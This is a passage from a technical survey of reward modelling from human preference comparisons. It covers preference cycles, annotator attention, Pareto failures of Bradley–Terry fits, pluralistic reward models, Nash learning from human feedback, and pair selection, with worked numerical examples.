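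*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers one explanation for such cycles, which is that a language model may draw on several internally consistent rankings and use different ones on different occasions. Pooling its answers then produces cycles, as pooling the rankings of Condorcet's three voters does. The paper's statistical model allows for several rankings and can recover them from the pooled answers. A user who gets only one answer sees the effect of only one ranking, which may differ a good deal from the average.

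### Differences that annotators miss

If annotators choose two answers about equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives them nearly equal scores. But annotators may also split evenly because they miss an important difference, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. Xing models this by writing the log odds of a comparison as

η + β·Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that an annotator would see after careful thought, β measures how much attention the annotator pays to that difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a preference for the answer shown first. (This η is separate from the minority share above.)

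If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, limited attention shrinks the scores but leaves the ranking correct. If attention varies between pairs, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose that A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and that annotators easily see why B is better than C but struggle to see why A is better than either. They might then produce the percentages above, with A beating each of the others 60% of the time and B beating C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first.

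Some defaults cause no cycles and are harder to detect. If annotators give every answer in a familiar format the same advantage, a single score can represent their choices perfectly, but that score measures a mixture of quality and format. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate the two, because any set of true values fits the data under some choice of defaults.

When attention is low, it takes many more labels to learn which of two answers is better. Suppose that β is known and there is no default tendency. If the better answer wins 73% of the time, Xing's lower bound for identifying it with 95% confidence is 4 labels. If attention is a tenth as high, the better answer wins only 52.5% of the time, and the bound rises to about 325 labels.

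*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic problem that some annotators may have no preference until asked, and make one up on the spot. Reward modelling assumes that annotators have a preference about the answers, that the task measures it, and that combining many comparisons removes the errors. Averaging the picks of annotators who had no preference gives a number that doesn't describe anything they wanted beforehand.

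### From comparing answers to choosing one

A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still choose bad answers. Suppose 1% of an AI system's answers have a serious flaw that makes them the worst, but the reward model scores them highest and ranks all the others correctly. Only 2% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed answer, so the reward model is 98% accurate. But best-of-100 sampling returns a flawed answer whenever the 100 answers include one, which happens 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem by making these high-scoring flawed answers more common.

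Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study when a learner can choose well. Every answer is either good or bad, and the AI system produces a good one with probability at least γ. The learner sees sample prompts, each with several answers and labels that show which are good. For a new prompt, it has to select a good answer from k candidates with probability at least 1 − ε. To make it likely enough that a good candidate exists, it is sufficient that

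k ≥ (1/γ)·ln(1/ε),

which is about 46 candidates for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that the learner can do this if and only if the class of possible rewards has a finite *alignment dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of answer pairs for which, however we choose one good answer from each pair, some reward in the class accepts all the chosen answers and rejects all the others. Hanneke and colleagues' method learns to compare two answers and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

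The alignment dimension is at most d, the VC dimension of homogeneous halfspaces, which is 4,096 for the Llama features above. Suppose a reward accepts an answer when w·φ(answer) exceeds some threshold. If it accepts one answer in a pair and rejects the other, the accepted answer has the higher score, so the halfspace with weights w correctly classifies the difference between their feature vectors. Homogeneous halfspaces can do this for every possible pattern on at most d pairs, which gives the bound.

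The theorem assumes that the labels are always correct and that the true reward belongs to the class. These assumptions fit mathematics or programming tasks where a computer can check the answer well, but they don't fit disagreements about taste. The theorem also concerns the amount of data rather than computing time.

### Preferences that everyone shares

If everyone prefers one answer to another, a reward model should presumably give the preferred answer a higher score. In social choice theory, this requirement is called *Pareto optimality*. The Bradley–Terry fit satisfies it when each answer has its own score and everyone ranks all the answers, but a linear reward may not.

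Suppose three people rank the answers X, Y and Z, which have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two people weight the features by (1, 1) and rank X, Y, Z. The third uses (−1, 0) and ranks Z, Y, X. The Bradley–Terry fit to their nine pairwise judgements has weights of about (0.47, 0). It gives the second feature no weight, although two people value it and the third is indifferent to it. A new answer with the features (−1, 2) scores 1 for all three people, while Z scores 0, so they all prefer the new answer. But its fitted reward is −0.47, which ranks it below Z.

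Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that this can also happen for answers in the training data, with the logistic loss, the hinge loss and many other convex losses. They add near copies of the original answers, which barely change the fitted weights, and place one copy so that everyone prefers it to its original but the fitted weights do not score it higher. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the published proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but that the theorem still holds once the vector is corrected.

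Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, trace the failure to disagreement on other pairs. When people disagree about a pair, a large difference in score produces a high loss whichever answer it favours. This limits the size of the weights, so they mainly fit common comparisons and comparisons between answers that are far apart.

More flexible rewards don't solve the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can also reverse a unanimous preference, as can simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two. Their example for polynomials of degree k needs k(k + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For a fixed set of answers, a flexible enough model can score each answer independently and avoid the reversal on the training data, but it may still fail on new answers.

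Empirical risk minimization (ERM) here means finding the linear reward whose ranking contradicts the fewest votes, which is NP-hard. Ge, Halpern and colleagues show that even this reward can reverse a unanimous preference, so an efficient exact algorithm would not prevent this failure.

One polynomial-time method respects unanimous preferences by filling the ranking from the top. For each position, it picks from the answers that a linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference, choosing the one that majorities prefer to the most other answers. Checking whether an answer can go in a position takes one linear program, so ranking m answers takes on the order of m² programs. The method also returns the majority's ranking whenever one exists and a linear reward can produce it. But it assumes that each person's ranking matches some linear reward, and it requires the majority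 preference on every pair, whereas real annotators usually judge only a few.

### Separate rewards for different people

When people have different tastes, separate reward models can have a lower minimum error than a shared one. Suppose 60% of users prefer concise answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, and each user picks the preferred kind 90% of the time. A concise answer then beats a detailed one in 58% of comparisons, so a shared reward has an error of at least 42%, while a separate reward for each group has an error of 10%.

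Training a separate reward model for each person would require too much data. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes an approach that needs less data per person. It uses a large data set from many people to learn K shared scoring functions, and each person's reward is a weighted sum of them. Adding a new person requires fitting only K weights, and Freedman cites work by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough.

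Each person's preferences are again a halfspace, but with few dimensions. With K = 5 weights, ten comparisons divide the possible weights into at most 512 cells, so a computer can easily find the best fit by checking every cell. But ten comparisons have 1,024 possible answer patterns, so five weights may fit up to half of those patterns perfectly. A perfect fit to ten answers is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right, especially if the person answers inconsistently.

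Someone must still decide how to combine the rewards when one answer has to serve everybody. Freedman proposes a jury of personal reward models that rank the candidate answers, with a vote to combine the rankings. The main version uses instant-runoff voting, in which adding a near copy of a candidate doesn't change the result. In tests with simulated people whose moral values were meant to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, the choice of jury and voting rule could substantially change the outcome. This choice is explicit in a jury but only implicit in the training data of a shared Bradley–Terry model.

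### Preference models that allow cycles

A *preference model* takes two answers together and predicts which one people prefer, without scoring either, so it is an improper learner. It can agree with majorities that form a cycle, which no reward function can do.

A system that uses such a model needs another way to choose an answer. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for a random mixture of answers such that no single answer beats the mixture more than half of the time. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that this method matches a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. In the running example, the mixture chooses A, B and C with probability 1/3 each and never chooses D. Each of the three beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so none has an advantage over the mixture.

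Cycles can also come from predicting a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Suppose that three answers are equally likely to receive each of these scores:

- A: 2, 4 or 9
- B: 1, 6 or 8
- C: 3, 5 or 7

A, B and C all have an average score of 5, but A outscores B, B outscores C, and C outscores A, each with probability 5/9. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds that AI judges that use such score distributions rarely produce cycles in practice, compared with judges that see both answers together.

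Allowing cycles has drawbacks. Scoring 100 answers takes 100 evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 4,950. If a developer later needs a ranking, finding the one that best agrees with the preference model is again hard. *Learning to Order Things* (2011) proves that it is NP-complete even when the model is a weighted sum of rules that each sort the items into just three levels. An exact search is still possible for a few dozen answers. Fitting cyclic votes also doesn't reveal what caused them. If annotators miss important differences, the model reproduces their mistakes.

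### Choosing which pairs to compare

Developers can also choose more informative comparisons, since Ge and colleagues showed that chosen pairs can reveal weights that a random sample cannot. The comparisons should also resemble those that the reward model will face later. In the experiment with Llama's features, Pukdee and colleagues measured how well each training set covered the differences that matter on the test pairs. The two safety-focused sets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had the poorest coverage and the lowest accuracy. SHP had the best coverage, but UltraFeedback gave higher accuracy, so coverage was not the only factor.

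Choosing which pairs to compare can help a reward model respect unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward respects them if the feature differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, though it can still contradict majorities. The features of real answers aren't spread this evenly, so developers could only approximate the condition by selecting pairs or giving some of them more weight.

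Choosing pairs of answers with nearly equal scores can help locate the boundary of the halfspace, but people judge these pairs least consistently. For this reason, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on strong preferences. This test has cleaner labels but doesn't measure accuracy on close calls.

Xing argues that when the difference between two items is large but hard to see, selecting other pairs cannot replace closer attention. More time, better information or AI assistance might help annotators notice the difference. In Xing's model, when the signal is weak, doubling annotators' attention cuts the number of labels needed to about a quarter.
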